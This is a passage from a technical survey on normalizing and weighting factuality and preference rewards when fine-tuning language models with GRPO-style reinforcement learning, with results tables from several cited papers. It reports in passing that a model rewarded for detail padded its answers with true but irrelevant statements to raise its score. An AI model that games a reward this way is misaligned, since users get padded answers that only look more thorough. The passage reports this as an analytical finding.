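In *LongWriter-Zero*, Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write texts of several thousand words using separate rewards for length, writing quality and format. They scaled each reward within its group to lie between −1 and 1, computed an advantage for each, and averaged the three advantages so that length or format could not dominate the writing score. With this combined reward, the model's rating on their writing benchmark rose from 200 to over 600 Elo points, the unit used in chess ratings. The rise shows that the whole method works, but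 it doesn't isolate the effect of the scaling. The writing reward also leaves out fine-grained factuality, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

Min–max scaling depends entirely on the highest and lowest scores. If the reward model gave B a score of 40 instead of 4, the other three answers would be scaled to −1, −0.95 and −0.90, making them almost indistinguishable. A developer could scale precision by its natural limits instead, but a reward model's output has no such limits. The formula also divides by zero when all answers score the same. If the program then divides each advantage by its standard deviation, as GRPO usually does, any linear scaling beforehand cancels out, and the result is the same as standardizing each reward separately.

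### Freezing the scale before training

Instead of using the current group, a developer can measure each reward's mean and spread once. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Quark Medical Alignment*, do this for a medical question-answering model at Alibaba, whose rewards range from 0-or-1 rules to the outputs of reward models. Before reinforcement learning begins, they sample many answers from the starting model on a validation set and record the mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$ of each reward $k$. Every later score is then converted with those fixed numbers:

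$$\tilde r_k=\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{r_k-\mu_k}{\sigma_k},\,-\delta,\,\delta\right),$$

where clipping cuts off values beyond a limit $\delta$, such as 5.

The main advantage of freezing the spreads is that the trade-off between the two scores stays the same for every prompt and at every step. With frozen spreads of 0.129 and 1.291 and equal weights, one unit of preference reward always counts as much as 0.1 of precision, except where clipping applies. However, the relative influence of the scores drifts as their actual spreads change. A judge's verdict has a standard deviation of 0.5 at a 50 percent win rate but only 0.3 at 90 percent, so it loses 40 percent of its effective weight as the win rate rises, even with the same settings. Clipping causes trouble if a reward moves far from its starting distribution, because all answers beyond the limit get the same value.

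Dividing each score by a fixed standard deviation from a validation set can still leave the two scores unbalanced, because the validation set contains many prompts, while GRPO compares answers to one. Suppose that average precision varies across prompts with a standard deviation of 0.20, while answers to the same prompt vary by only 0.05. The overall standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.20^2+0.05^2}$, or 0.206, and dividing by it leaves a within-prompt standard deviation of only 0.24. For a preference reward that varies by 1 across prompts and by 1 within them, the corresponding figure is 0.71. With equal weights, preference would therefore have almost three times the influence. Bradley–Terry rewards add a further distortion because their zero point is arbitrary for each prompt, so meaningless differences between prompts can inflate the fixed standard deviation. Subtracting each prompt's average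 before measuring the standard deviation would avoid both errors.

Xu and colleagues report that a score they call honesty rose from 0.770 in the supervised model to 0.830 after training with normalized rewards, while average length grew from 425 to 573. The comparison covers all of the reinforcement learning, so it can't isolate the effect of freezing the statistics.

### Updating the scale during training

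Running statistics replace the fixed mean and spread with averages over recent answers. After each batch, a program might move the stored mean and spread a small step towards the batch's values. This method needs no sampling run before training, and the statistics stay current even when the policy changes a lot.

Xu and colleagues argue against updating the mean and spread during training because the policy changes fastest early on. Both values then fluctuate, so the same answer earns a different reward from one step to the next, and the policy updates can oscillate. Their argument is plausible, but the size of the problem must depend on how quickly the stored values follow the batches, since updating them very slowly is almost the same as freezing them.

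Updating the statistics changes the trade-off the policy learns between preference and precision, even when the updates are smooth. If the spread of precision falls from 0.10 to 0.05 while that of preference stays the same, each point of precision counts twice as much, so a unit of preference offsets only half as large a loss of precision as before. Updating therefore keeps the relative influence of the two scores roughly constant but changes the exchange rate between them, whereas freezing the statistics fixes the exchange rate and lets the relative influence change.

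### Normalizing before or after adding

Most GRPO training normalizes within the group of answers. Subtracting the group's average is only half of GRPO's usual advantage. The original version also divides by the standard deviation of the totals:

$$A_j^{\text{GRPO}}=\frac{R_j-\bar R}{\sigma_R},$$

where $R_j$ is the weighted sum for answer $j$. The division keeps the size of the updates steady, but it multiplies every advantage in the group by the same number. If preference has ten times the influence of factuality before the division, it has ten times the influence afterwards.

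In January 2026 Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, proposed reversing the order. Their method, group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization, works as follows:

1. For each reward separately, subtract the group's average and divide by the group's standard deviation.
2. Multiply each standardized reward by its weight and add them up.
3. Subtract the average of these sums over all answers in the batch and divide by their standard deviation.

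The last step stops the advantages from growing as developers add more rewards. Without it, some runs failed to converge. For the four answers in the table, the first two steps with equal weights give 0, 1.55, −0.77 and −0.77.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the difference with two answers and two rewards that can each be 0 or 1. Here, let one reward mean that every claim passes the fact check and the other that the judge prefers the answer. Suppose the first answer gets neither reward. If the second gets one, the totals are 0 and 1, and GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and +0.71. If the second gets both, the totals are 0 and 2, but the advantages are the same, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap. Before the batch step, GDPO gives ±0.71 for one reward and ±1.41 for both, so it reinforces an answer more strongly when it is better on both rewards.

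Leaving out GRPO's division would also separate these two cases, with advantages of ±0.5 and ±1. Liu and colleagues reply that in larger groups this produces far fewer distinct advantage values than GDPO does, and they treat the number of distinct values as a measure of how much information the training signal keeps. One of their examples doesn't support the claim. In it, three answers get (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other, so every total is 1, and they state that GDPO would give non-zero advantages. The standardized scores for each reward are non-zero, but those for one reward are the negatives of those for the other, so with equal weights they add up to zero.

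Counting distinct advantages is a questionable measure in any case. A developer who chooses a weighted sum has decided that answers with equal totals are equally good, and giving them the same advantage follows from that decision. GDPO also treats some different answers alike. In the table, C and D have raw totals of 2.7 and 3.6 but tie after standardization. What GDPO changes is the exchange rate within each group, which becomes

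$$\frac{w_p}{w_f}\cdot\frac{\sigma_f}{\sigma_p}.$$

The case for GDPO therefore rests on whether equal influence within each group trains better models.

### Experiments on the order

Liu and colleagues compared the two orders on three tasks. In tool calling, the model must produce correct calls to external programs in a required format. In mathematics, it must find the right answer in at most 4,000 tokens. In programming, its code must pass tests within the same limit. A selection of the results, in percent:

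| Task and model | Measure | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, Qwen2.5-1.5B | accuracy | 17.9 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| | correct format | 4.7 | 76.3 | 80.7 |
| Tool calling, Qwen2.5-3B | accuracy | 31.9 | 39.2 | 40.9 |
| | correct format | 58.4 | 81.6 | 82.2 |
| AIME mathematics, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | accuracy | 29.8 | 23.1 | 29.4 |
| | answers over the limit | 91.5 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
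| AIME mathematics, DeepSeek-R1-7B | accuracy | 55.4 | 50.2 | 53.1 |
| | answers over the limit | 85.6 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| CodeContests programming, DeepSeek-R1-7B | tests passed | 47.3 | 63.2 | 65.8 |
| | answers over the limit | 83.0 | 14.2 | 14.3 |

The tool-calling figures are averages over five runs. Across the three models and five mathematics benchmarks, GDPO was more accurate than GRPO in ten of fifteen comparisons, less accurate in four, and tied in one. It broke the length limit less often in all fifteen. Standardization may explain why, since it still penalizes violations heavily when they are rare. A single overlong answer among sixteen gets a standardized length score of −3.75.

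Removing the division from GRPO worked badly in tool calling. Accuracy with the 1.5B model was 29.3 percent, and no answer had the correct format. The two rewards have the same relative influence with or without the division, so an imbalance between them can't by itself explain the failure. Liu and colleagues attribute it to unstable training.

None of these tasks tests factuality. Their rewards check tool calls, final answers, code and length, which a program can verify almost exactly. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026), from Apple, comes closer with a factuality reward for image captions. The reward is the share of a caption's claims that a model can confirm in the image and that refer to something a person could point at. *BalCapRL* combines it with recall against a reference caption and a language-quality score, each between 0 and 1, and weights the three equally when training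 Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

| Training | Correctness and completeness | Usefulness for answering questions | Preference in paired comparisons | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.3 | 70.0 | −34.0 | 131 |
| Normalize each reward, then add | 52.0 | 75.0 | −12.0 | 203 |
| Add, then normalize | 38.0 | 67.0 | −71.8 | 96 |

Adding the rewards first left the model worse than before training on all three quality measures. Ye and colleagues attribute this to plain GRPO treating answers with equal totals alike, even when their individual rewards differ. The shorter captions suggest another possible cause, which is that precision may have dominated the sum, leaving recall too weak to stop the model from raising precision by writing less. This experiment is the closest evidence on combining a factuality score with a quality score, but it checked captions against images, not answers against search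 results.

*Two is better than one* (Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues, 2026) reports the cleanest test of effective weight. The researchers train Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics without giving it the correct answers. One reward measures agreement among the model's sampled answers, and the other measures self-certainty, which is how strongly the model favours particular next tokens. The two versions of the training use the same prompts, random seeds and optimizer, and differ only in whether the rewards are added before or after normalizing. Both versions give advantages with a standard deviation of about 1, so the overall size of the updates cannot explain a difference in results.

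On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, normalizing each reward before adding them gave a peak accuracy of 73.0 percent, against 69.4 percent for adding them before normalizing. By step 280, the accuracies were 67.2 and 46.5 percent. Joarder and colleagues also measured how strongly each reward influenced the token probabilities. Although the nominal weights were equal throughout, self-certainty had 10 to 20 times as much influence as agreement when they added first, and about the same influence when they normalized first.

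Equalizing helped here partly because the dominant reward, self-certainty, was a poor training signal. The same model trained on self-certainty alone ended with an accuracy of 0 percent. If the reward with the larger spread had been the more reliable one, reducing its influence could have made the model worse.

### Normalizing by correlation

Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, analysed GRPO's division in September 2026. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the covariances between its parts. With two weighted rewards,

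$$\sigma_R^2 = w_f^2\sigma_f^2 + w_p^2\sigma_p^2 + 2\,w_f w_p\,\sigma_f\sigma_p\,\rho,$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between them. When the rewards tend to rise together, the denominator grows and every advantage in the group shrinks. When they conflict, the advantages grow. GRPO thus adjusts the size of its updates to the relation between the rewards, but the reward with the largest spread dominates the adjustment. In an example with three rewards, two have a correlation of 0.98, yet the variance of the third alone makes up 91.1 percent of the total.

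Hu and colleagues therefore replace the covariances in the denominator with correlations. For two rewards the denominator becomes $\sqrt{2+2\rho}$, plus a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero. The numerator stays the same. On the four answers from the start, where $\rho$ is −0.4, the methods give:

| Answer | Plain GRPO | CorrGRPO | GDPO before the batch step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.08 | −1.23 | 0.00 |
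| B | +1.24 | +1.41 | +1.55 |
| C | −0.44 | −0.50 | −0.77 |
| D | +0.28 | +0.32 | −0.77 |

CorrGRPO makes the group's advantages 14 percent larger and still ranks the most factual answer last. It is designed to preserve the balance that the developer's weights produce, so it doesn't solve the problem of a preference reward in larger units. It also makes the advantages depend on the rewards' units again, a dependence that GRPO's division had removed. Multiplying all the rewards by ten leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged but multiplies CorrGRPO's by ten. With only two rewards, the advantages can also become enormous when the rewards conflict perfectly, because at $\rho=-1$ the denominator shrinks to the tiny constant.

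The results are nevertheless good on programming, where Hu and colleagues combine seven rewards, including ones for syntax, passing tests and speed. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the share of problems solved at the first attempt, averaged over four benchmarks, was 47.3 percent with GRPO, 48.9 with GDPO and 51.5 with CorrGRPO. The same experiments also test GDPO independently. On the three smaller models, GDPO's averages were within 0.2 points of GRPO's in either direction, so its advantage in Liu and colleagues' own tests doesn't carry over to every mix of rewards. On tool calling, CorrGRPO beat GRPO by about 2.7 points with both Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. These experiments don't measure factuality either.

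### A different exchange rate for every prompt

When each score is normalized within each group, the trade-off between preference and precision is no longer the same for every prompt. Suppose a developer uses GDPO with equal weights, and the preference reward has a standard deviation of 1 on every prompt. On a familiar subject, all the answers are about equally accurate, and precision has a standard deviation of 0.02. One point of preference reward then offsets a 0.02 drop in precision, which is less than one claim in an answer of thirty claims. On an obscure subject, some answers are mostly right and others mostly invented, and precision has a standard deviation of 0.20. One point of preference reward then offsets a 0.20 drop, or six claims in thirty.

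The rate at which a higher preference score can make up for lower accuracy is most lenient where the choice of answer affects accuracy most, a pattern few developers would choose on purpose. The two scores have the same relative influence on both subjects, but this means that a large difference in accuracy affects the combined reward no more than a small one.

Small differences create the opposite problem. If four answers have factuality scores of 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.81, their standard deviation is 0.005, and standardization turns the scores into −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and +1.5. Scores of 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.9 produce the same four numbers. The difference of 0.01 may mean only that one answer has 25 supported claims out of 31 and the others have 24 out of 30. It may also be verifier noise, since one wrong label among 30 claims changes the score by 0.033, more than three times the difference.

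The effect on the ranking can be large. If these four answers have the preference rewards from the opening table (1, 4, 2 and 3), the second answer leads the fourth by one unit, and under the Bradley–Terry model people would choose it over the fourth 73 percent of the time. The fourth answer leads by only 0.01 in precision. But with equal weights, GDPO's sums before the batch step are 0.66 for the second answer and 1.89 for the fourth, so a precision gap that may be a labelling error outweighs a clear preference. The batch step doesn't correct this, because it rescales every sum in the batch in the same way.

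Plain GRPO amplifies noise too, but only when the totals are nearly equal. With a yes-or-no judge, this happens when all four answers win or all four lose and their precisions are close. If verdicts were independent, all four would match one time in eight at a 50 percent win rate, and about two times in three at 90 percent. The problem would become more common as the policy improved. Subtracting the average without dividing by the standard deviation avoids it, since the answer with 0.81 then gets an advantage of only 0.0075.

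A developer who wants to keep per-group normalization can add a constant to the standard deviation before dividing. Developers already add a tiny constant to avoid division by zero, but a larger one would also reduce the effect of noise. Adding 0.05 cuts the advantage from the 0.01 difference from 1.5 to 0.14, while the advantage of the answer with 0.9 in a group of 0.2s falls only to 1.31. Another option is to divide every group by one typical within-prompt spread, averaged over many prompts. A given difference in factuality would then again offset the same difference in preference on every prompt, and small differences would stay small, but the factuality score would influence some prompts more than others.

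Choosing the constant sensibly requires an estimate of the verifier's noise. Running the verifier several times on the same answers would show how much precision varies between runs, but it would not reveal errors that the verifier repeats every time.

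## Choosing the weights

After putting the two scores on one scale, developers still have to choose the weight that multiplies each score. Many pick the weights by hand. Others train several models with different weights and compare them, use a program that picks the weights for each prompt, or let the training algorithm adjust them as it runs. Some research, such as *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards* (Ghari, Sciabola and Wang, 2025), assumes that the weights are already known.

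### Weights set by hand

Peng and colleagues call their reward system RewardAgent. It adds the scores from one or more automatic checks to a preference reward:

$$r(x,y) = \lambda\,p(x,y) + \sum_{i \in A_x} w_i\,a_i(x,y).$$

Here $p$ is the preference reward from ArmoRM, each $a_i$ is the score from one check, such as factuality or instruction-following, and $A_x$ is the set of checks that apply to prompt $x$. $\lambda$ is the weight on preference, whereas in Chen and colleagues' reward it is the weight on detail. Peng and colleagues set $\lambda$ and every $w_i$ to 1.0. Equal weights don't necessarily give factuality and preference equal influence. The factuality check scores answers between 0 and 1, so its influence depends on how widely ArmoRM's scores vary.

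At Baidu, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, gave the preference reward a weight of 0.1. Their method scores factuality without any searches during training. Beforehand, they sample eight answers to each question from the pretrained model, check the claims against Wikipedia and keep the important supported ones as a checklist of about eleven facts. The reward is

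$$R = a\,R_{\text{recall}} + b\,R_{\text{precision}} + c\,R_{\text{truth}} + 0.1\,p + R_{\text{length}} + R_{\text{format}}, \qquad a+b+c=1.$$

$R_{\text{recall}}$ is the share of checklist facts that the answer states correctly. $R_{\text{precision}}$ is the same share, counting only the facts the answer addresses. $R_{\text{truth}}$ is the average score that a small model trained on the verified claims gives to the claims in the answer. The last two terms penalize overlong answers and broken formatting.

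The preference reward partly replaces the KL penalty here. The policy starts from a pretrained model without instruction tuning, and Li and colleagues consider a standard KL penalty unsuitable for it, so they rely on $p$ to keep the text readable. When they trained an instruction-tuned model instead, they dropped $p$ and used the KL penalty, and precision on LongFact still rose from 78.8 to 80.8 percent. The weight of 0.1 is therefore hard to interpret as a judgment of how much good writing matters relative to truth.

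Chen and colleagues also use 0.1, but their weight multiplies a verdict of 0 or 1, so it can add at most 0.1 to the reward. The Baidu weight multiplies the output of a Skywork reward model, which has no fixed range. If the model's scores for the eight answers in a group had a standard deviation of 3, the weighted scores would have a standard deviation of 0.3, which is larger than most factuality scores would have in the same group. Li and colleagues tried several values of $a$, $b$ and $c$ but kept the 0.1 in every run.

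### A router for each prompt

In RewardAgent, a language model called the router selects which checks to run based on the prompt. Peng and colleagues give it a short description of each check and when to use it. Leaving a check out has the same effect as setting its weight to zero for that prompt. The router can't assign a weight between zero and one, and Peng and colleagues leave adapting the weights to each prompt for future work.

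Such weights would suit GRPO, which compares each answer only with other answers to the same prompt, so every comparison would still use a single set of weights.

The difficulty is getting the router to choose correctly. Peng and colleagues compared their router with ideal choices, which meant running only the factuality check on two benchmarks of factual correctness and only the instruction check on a third. When GPT-4o mini ran the system, ideal routing raised accuracy by two to four percentage points. With the smaller Llama3-8B Instruct, it raised accuracy from 66.4 to 79.5 percent on RM-Bench. On JudgeBench, where guessing would give 50 percent, accuracy rose from 52.9 to 73.1 percent, so the small router's mistakes had removed most of the benefit of checking facts.

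A router also depends on the prompt to indicate how serious a factual error would be. If a user asks what a medicine is for, the answer may mention a dose, which a router can't detect from the question alone.

### Comparing trained models

A sweep is a more direct method. The developer trains one model for each setting of the weights, measures all of them on separate prompts and keeps the best. This works only if the measurements capture what the developer wants and the best setting is close to one of those tried. It also takes a lot of compute. Chen and colleagues used 40 H100 GPUs (Nvidia's data-centre chips) for their online training and another 32 for the verifier. Trying five values for each of two weights would take 25 such runs.

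Five models were trained from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with different settings of $\lambda$, the weight on detail, and $\mu$, the weight on the judge's verdict. The training prompts were synthetic fact-seeking questions.

The evaluation used different models from those that produced the rewards. During training, the base model judged the answers, and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct extracted and verified the claims. For the evaluation, GPT-4o judged each answer against the base model's, and the original VeriScore's fine-tuned models checked the claims. Chen and colleagues chose a stronger judge for the evaluation partly to see whether gains under a weak judge would carry over to a stronger one. The table gives averages over six benchmarks, with precision and win rate in percent and claims counted per answer.

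| Reward terms | $\lambda$ | $\mu$ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | – | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision, detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision, judge | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| Precision, detail, judge | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
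| Precision, detail, judge | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

Training on precision alone cut unsupported claims by more than half, but GPT-4o preferred the base model's answers more often than not. Adding a small reward for detail raised precision by another five points, while the win rate against the base model fell to 36.9 percent. The rise in precision is odd, since rewarding extra claims should make the model less cautious. Chen and colleagues read the answers and found more general statements that were true but less relevant to the question. Such filler raises both precision and the detail level.

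Adding the judge's verdict to the reward weakened the incentive to write filler. With $\lambda = 0.01$, supported claims fell from 38.3 to 32.8 and the win rate rose by 15 points, while precision fell by 7.4 points. Precision probably fell partly because the model dropped supported but irrelevant claims, although the table doesn't separate relevant claims from irrelevant ones.

Chen and colleagues chose $\lambda = 0$ and $\mu = 0.1$ for their main model. This model has the highest win rate in the table, and its precision is only 1.6 points below that of the model trained on precision alone. They consider $\lambda = 0.01$ with the same $\mu$ equally reasonable for someone who wants more detail and doesn't mind some related information. They tested only one positive value of $\mu$, so the table can't show whether 0.05 or 0.2 would have worked better.

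At $\lambda = 0.1$ the answers contain 88 percent more supported claims than the base model's, but the win rate drops below 50 percent again. Precision is only about a point lower than the main model's, but the answers are much longer, so the number of unsupported claims per answer rises from 10.8 to 17.0.

The model writes so much more because longer answers get a higher total reward. At $\lambda = 0.1$, going from 29.0 to 44.2 supported claims adds $\lambda \log(45.2/30.0) = 0.041$, while the drops in precision and win rate subtract 0.011 and 0.009. At $\lambda = 0.01$, the extra claims would add only 0.004, so the same change would lower the total. These figures are approximate because they use evaluation averages.

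The table has no margins of error, and a later attempt to reproduce the main gains failed. The table's most reliable result may be the large drop in win rate when the judge's verdict is missing.

### Changing one weight in 2023

Changing the weight of one reward can also alter the scores for the others, even when their weights stay the same. Wu and colleagues showed this in 2023 with T5-large, a small model by current standards, which answered questions from passages supplied with the prompt. Their usual weights were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness. In one experiment they changed only the relevance weight, and in another they removed each reward in turn.

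| Weights (relevance, factuality, completeness) | Questions | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.5, 0.3 | test | 0.637 | 0.760 | −0.231 | 75 |
| 0.3, 0.5, 0.3 | test | 0.513 | 0.816 | 0.139 | 99 |
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | test | 0.425 | 0.860 | 0.241 | 110 |
| 0.3, 0.5, 0.3 | development | 0.516 | 0.825 | 0.266 | 102 |
| 0, 0.5, 0.3 | development | 0.249 | 0.771 | 0.742 | 179 |
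| 0.3, 0, 0.3 | development | 0.716 | 0.640 | −0.177 | 78 |
| 0.3, 0.5, 0 | development | 0.565 | 0.799 | 0.123 | 94 |

The relevance and factuality columns give the share of text segments in which the reward model found no error. Completeness is a reward model's average output and has no natural unit.

Lowering the relevance weight from 0.4 to 0.2, with the factuality weight held at 0.5, raised factuality from 0.760 to 0.860. Wu and colleagues explain that the relevance reward penalizes background material, so the model answered directly and drew less on the passages. With a lower relevance weight, the model used more of the passages, which made its answers longer, more complete and more accurate.

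Removing the relevance reward entirely lowered the factuality score in this set-up to 0.771, from 0.825 with the normal weights on the same questions. The best relevance weight for factuality seems to lie between 0 and 0.3. A developer who tested only 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 would see factuality improve as the weight fell, with no sign that the trend reverses.

Relevance also has more influence than its nominal weight suggests. Wu and colleagues give one factuality reward per sentence, but one relevance reward for each part of a sentence separated by a comma or semicolon. A sentence with one comma can therefore gain or lose 0.6 for relevance but only 0.5 for factuality.

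All three scores come from the reward models used to train the policy, so they may partly reflect how well it learned to get high scores from those models. Wu and colleagues also read the answers to 30 questions, and 24 fitted the pattern.

### When one reward is easier to earn

Changing a weight can also have almost no effect. In Liu and colleagues' mathematics task, the reward for staying within the length limit is easier to earn than the reward for a correct answer. With DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 training steps, while correctness fell at first.

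To make correctness the priority for DeepSeek-R1-7B, Liu and colleagues kept the correctness weight at 1 and lowered the length weight from 1.0 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. At 0.75 and 0.5, the share of overlong answers on AIME, a set of competition problems, changed by no more than 0.4 percentage points with GRPO and 1.3 with GDPO. It clearly rose with both methods only at 0.25. They conclude that a model often concentrates on the easier reward whatever the weights, but the result at 0.25 shows that a large enough change in weight does have an effect.

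The exchange rate offers a likely explanation. Suppose the model has a probability $q_{\text{short}}$ of solving a problem within the limit and $q_{\text{long}}$ if it runs over. With a length weight of $w$, running over raises the expected reward only if

$$q_{\text{long}} - q_{\text{short}} > w.$$

At $w = 1$ this can never happen. At $w = 0.5$ the extra tokens must raise the chance of a correct answer by more than 50 percentage points, which is likely for few problems. At $w = 0.25$ a gain of just over 25 points is enough. The inequality describes the plain sum. GDPO's exchange rate also depends on the spread of each reward, but the sudden change at a low weight is consistent with both methods.

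Liu and colleagues then gave the length reward only to correct answers. Under this rule, lowering the reward's weight from 1.0 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of overlong answers, as a developer would expect. At equal weights, GDPO's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1 percent without the rule to 57.7 percent with it, but the share of overlong answers also rose, from 0.2 to 12.3 percent.

None of these runs included a factuality score, but preference may similarly be easier to raise than factuality. A model can learn a popular layout quickly, but it can only state facts it already knows. If the layout doesn't lower precision, the policy should learn it at any positive preference weight, given enough training, so the weight matters only where raising the preference score lowers accuracy.

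### Weights that change during training

An algorithm can also recalculate the weights at every step. A different group, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, proposed a method called GAPO. It uses each objective's *gradient*, the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters raises that objective fastest. A long gradient means that the objective rises steeply. One update works as follows:

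1. Compute the gradient $g_i$ of each objective separately.
2. Divide each gradient by its length raised to a power $p$, which the developer sets to 1 or 2.
3. Find the non-negative weights $\alpha_i$, adding up to 1, that make the weighted sum of the rescaled gradients as short as possible.
4. Move the parameters a small step in the direction of that sum.
5. Repeat until the shortest sum has length zero.

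A small enough step along the sum improves every objective unless the sum is zero, in which case no small step can improve them all. To save memory, Li and colleagues compute the gradients for the model's last layer only.

GAPO modifies an older method, the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which leaves out the second step. Suppose that the factuality gradient has length 1, the preference gradient has length 4, and they are at right angles. The three versions then give these ratios:

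| Method | Weight on factuality : weight on preference | Gain in factuality : gain in preference |
|---|---|---|
| MGDA | 16 : 1 | 1 : 1 |
| GAPO with $p=1$ | 4 : 1 | 1 : 4 |
| GAPO with $p=2$ | 1 : 1 | 1 : 16 |

MGDA makes both scores rise at the same rate. Li and colleagues object that this holds back an objective with a lot of room to improve when another has little left. They treat a large gradient as a sign of such room, so their method, GAPO, lets the objective with the larger gradient improve faster.

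That assumption is doubtful when the rewards have arbitrary units. Multiplying a preference reward by four makes its gradient four times as long but doesn't give the policy any more to learn. Setting $p = 1$ cancels the change of units, much as standardizing a score does. When the gradients are at right angles, setting $p = 2$ gives the same direction as an unweighted sum, so the balance again depends on the arbitrary units.

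With only two objectives, $p = 1$ also makes the third step unnecessary. The two gradients then have equal length, so each gets a weight of $\alpha = 1/2$, unless they point the same way, in which case the weights make no difference. Like standardizing, the method can amplify the verifier's noise, in this case when the factuality gradient is short.

Li and colleagues tested GAPO on Mistral-7B with rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness, not factuality. On the PKU-SafeRLHF data, the starting model scored 2.33 for helpfulness and 1.78 for harmlessness. MGDA reached 7.34 and 5.94, GAPO with $p=1$ reached 7.48 and 7.92, and GAPO with $p=2$ reached 7.67 and 6.81. Ordinary training for helpfulness alone gave 9.52 and −11.77, so these two objectives conflict strongly. Factuality and preference might conflict less, because a preference reward often already favors truthful answers to some extent.

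GAPO doesn't account for which objective matters more, so Li and colleagues added a version, P-GAPO, that multiplies each objective's gradient, scaled to length 1, by a number expressing a user's priorities. Someone still has to choose these weights, although they are on a more convenient scale. Other methods raise a weight whenever its score falls below a required minimum, but someone has to choose the minimum.

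### Which measure picks the winner

In Chen and colleagues' table, a different model does best in each column of results. The model trained on precision and detail has the highest precision, and the one trained on precision alone has the fewest unsupported claims. The main model has the highest win rate, and the model with $\lambda = 0.1$ has the most supported claims. Combining columns into an F1 score doesn't identify a single best model either. Calculated from the table's averages, F1 is highest for the model trained on precision and detail when $K = 32$, and for the one with $\lambda = 0.1$ when $K = 64$.

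The Baidu researchers' sweep over their three factuality weights shows the same disagreement. All six models also gave the preference reward a weight of 0.1. The scores are in percent, and Factory is a benchmark of difficult prompts that people have verified.

| Weights (recall, precision, truthfulness) | FActScore | LongFact F1@64 | LongFact win rate | Factory F1@64 | Factory win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
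| 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 48.8 | 69.5 | 95.0 | 24.8 | **81.5** |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 55.7 | 71.3 | **96.4** | 29.0 | 79.3 |
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 57.5 | **73.7** | 95.4 | 29.2 | 70.3 |
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 61.2 | 73.3 | 94.6 | **30.9** | 65.5 |
| 0, 1/3, 2/3 | 69.5 | 68.5 | 49.2 | 29.0 | 22.9 |
| 0, 0, 1 | **69.6** | 68.5 | 36.8 | 29.6 | 15.3 |

Each of five measures has a different best setting. Li and colleagues call the setting in the fourth row optimal, although it leads on only three of the twelve measures they report. The win rates also depend on the judge's instructions. Li and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to rank answers by factuality and comprehensiveness, which favours long answers more than asking about readability would.

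The choice of a final model can imply a different weighting from the one in the reward. Chen and colleagues chose their main model over the one trained on precision and detail, giving up 6.4 points of precision for 17.5 points of win rate. If the two scores are combined linearly, this choice implies that win rate has at least 0.37 times the weight of precision. In the training reward, it had 0.1 times the weight. With that weighting, the other model would score higher on the evaluation, by 0.78 to 0.74.

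This may be consistent, since the training judge was weaker than GPT-4o and a developer may use whatever weights produce a model they like. But you therefore can't tell from the weights in a published reward how much accuracy the developer was willing to give up. The comparison between finished models is better evidence of that.

In these experiments, the researchers made that comparison themselves, mostly with scores from other language models. Chen and colleagues did no human evaluation because of the cost, citing an estimate of four dollars to check one long answer. Wu and colleagues suggest that different weights could suit users with different needs, but users would still get whichever model the developer trained. If they could choose, a patient checking a dose might prefer the model with the fewest unsupported claims, and a student who wants a readable overview might prefer the one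 with the highest win rate.

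## Mapping the achievable trade-offs: the Pareto front

Before offering different models to a patient and a student, a developer has to find out which combinations of factuality and preference are achievable. A sweep over the weights can show this as well as identify the single best model. The developer plots every model from the sweep, with average factuality on the horizontal axis and average preference on the vertical axis, and discards each model that another one dominates.

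The remaining points approximate the *Pareto front*, the set of achievable outcomes where raising one score means lowering the other. They may not lie exactly on it, because a longer run or an untried weighting might produce a model that dominates one of them.

Chen and colleagues compared six models. Their main model beats the base model, and the two models trained on precision, detail and the judge's verdict together, on both precision and win rate. Discarding those three leaves the main model and two others. If the number of supported claims were a third objective, only the base model would be discarded.

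### Why a sum finds only the outer edge

For any choice of weights, outcomes with the same weighted total lie on a straight line in the plot, and the ratio of the weights sets its slope. Raising the total moves the line up and to the right, so the best outcome is the last achievable one the line touches.

A front is *convex* where it bulges outward and *concave* where it has a dent. For each point on a bulge, there is a slope at which a line moving outward touches that point last. This isn't true of points in a dent, because a line through one can move further out and still touch the front on one side of the dent. *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front* (2020), a paper on classifiers, illustrates this with tangent lines. *GaussianPSL* (2025) credits the result to earlier work on optimization, including a 1997 paper by Das and Dennis.

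The table shows the effect for the three remaining models. Its last three columns give weighted sums of precision and win rate, with weights that add up to 1.

| Training reward | Precision | Win rate | Sum, 0.5 on precision | Sum, 0.73 on precision | Sum, 0.9 on precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision and detail | 74.5 | 36.9 | 55.7 | 64.3 | **70.7** |
| Precision only | 69.7 | 43.5 | 56.6 | 62.6 | 67.1 |
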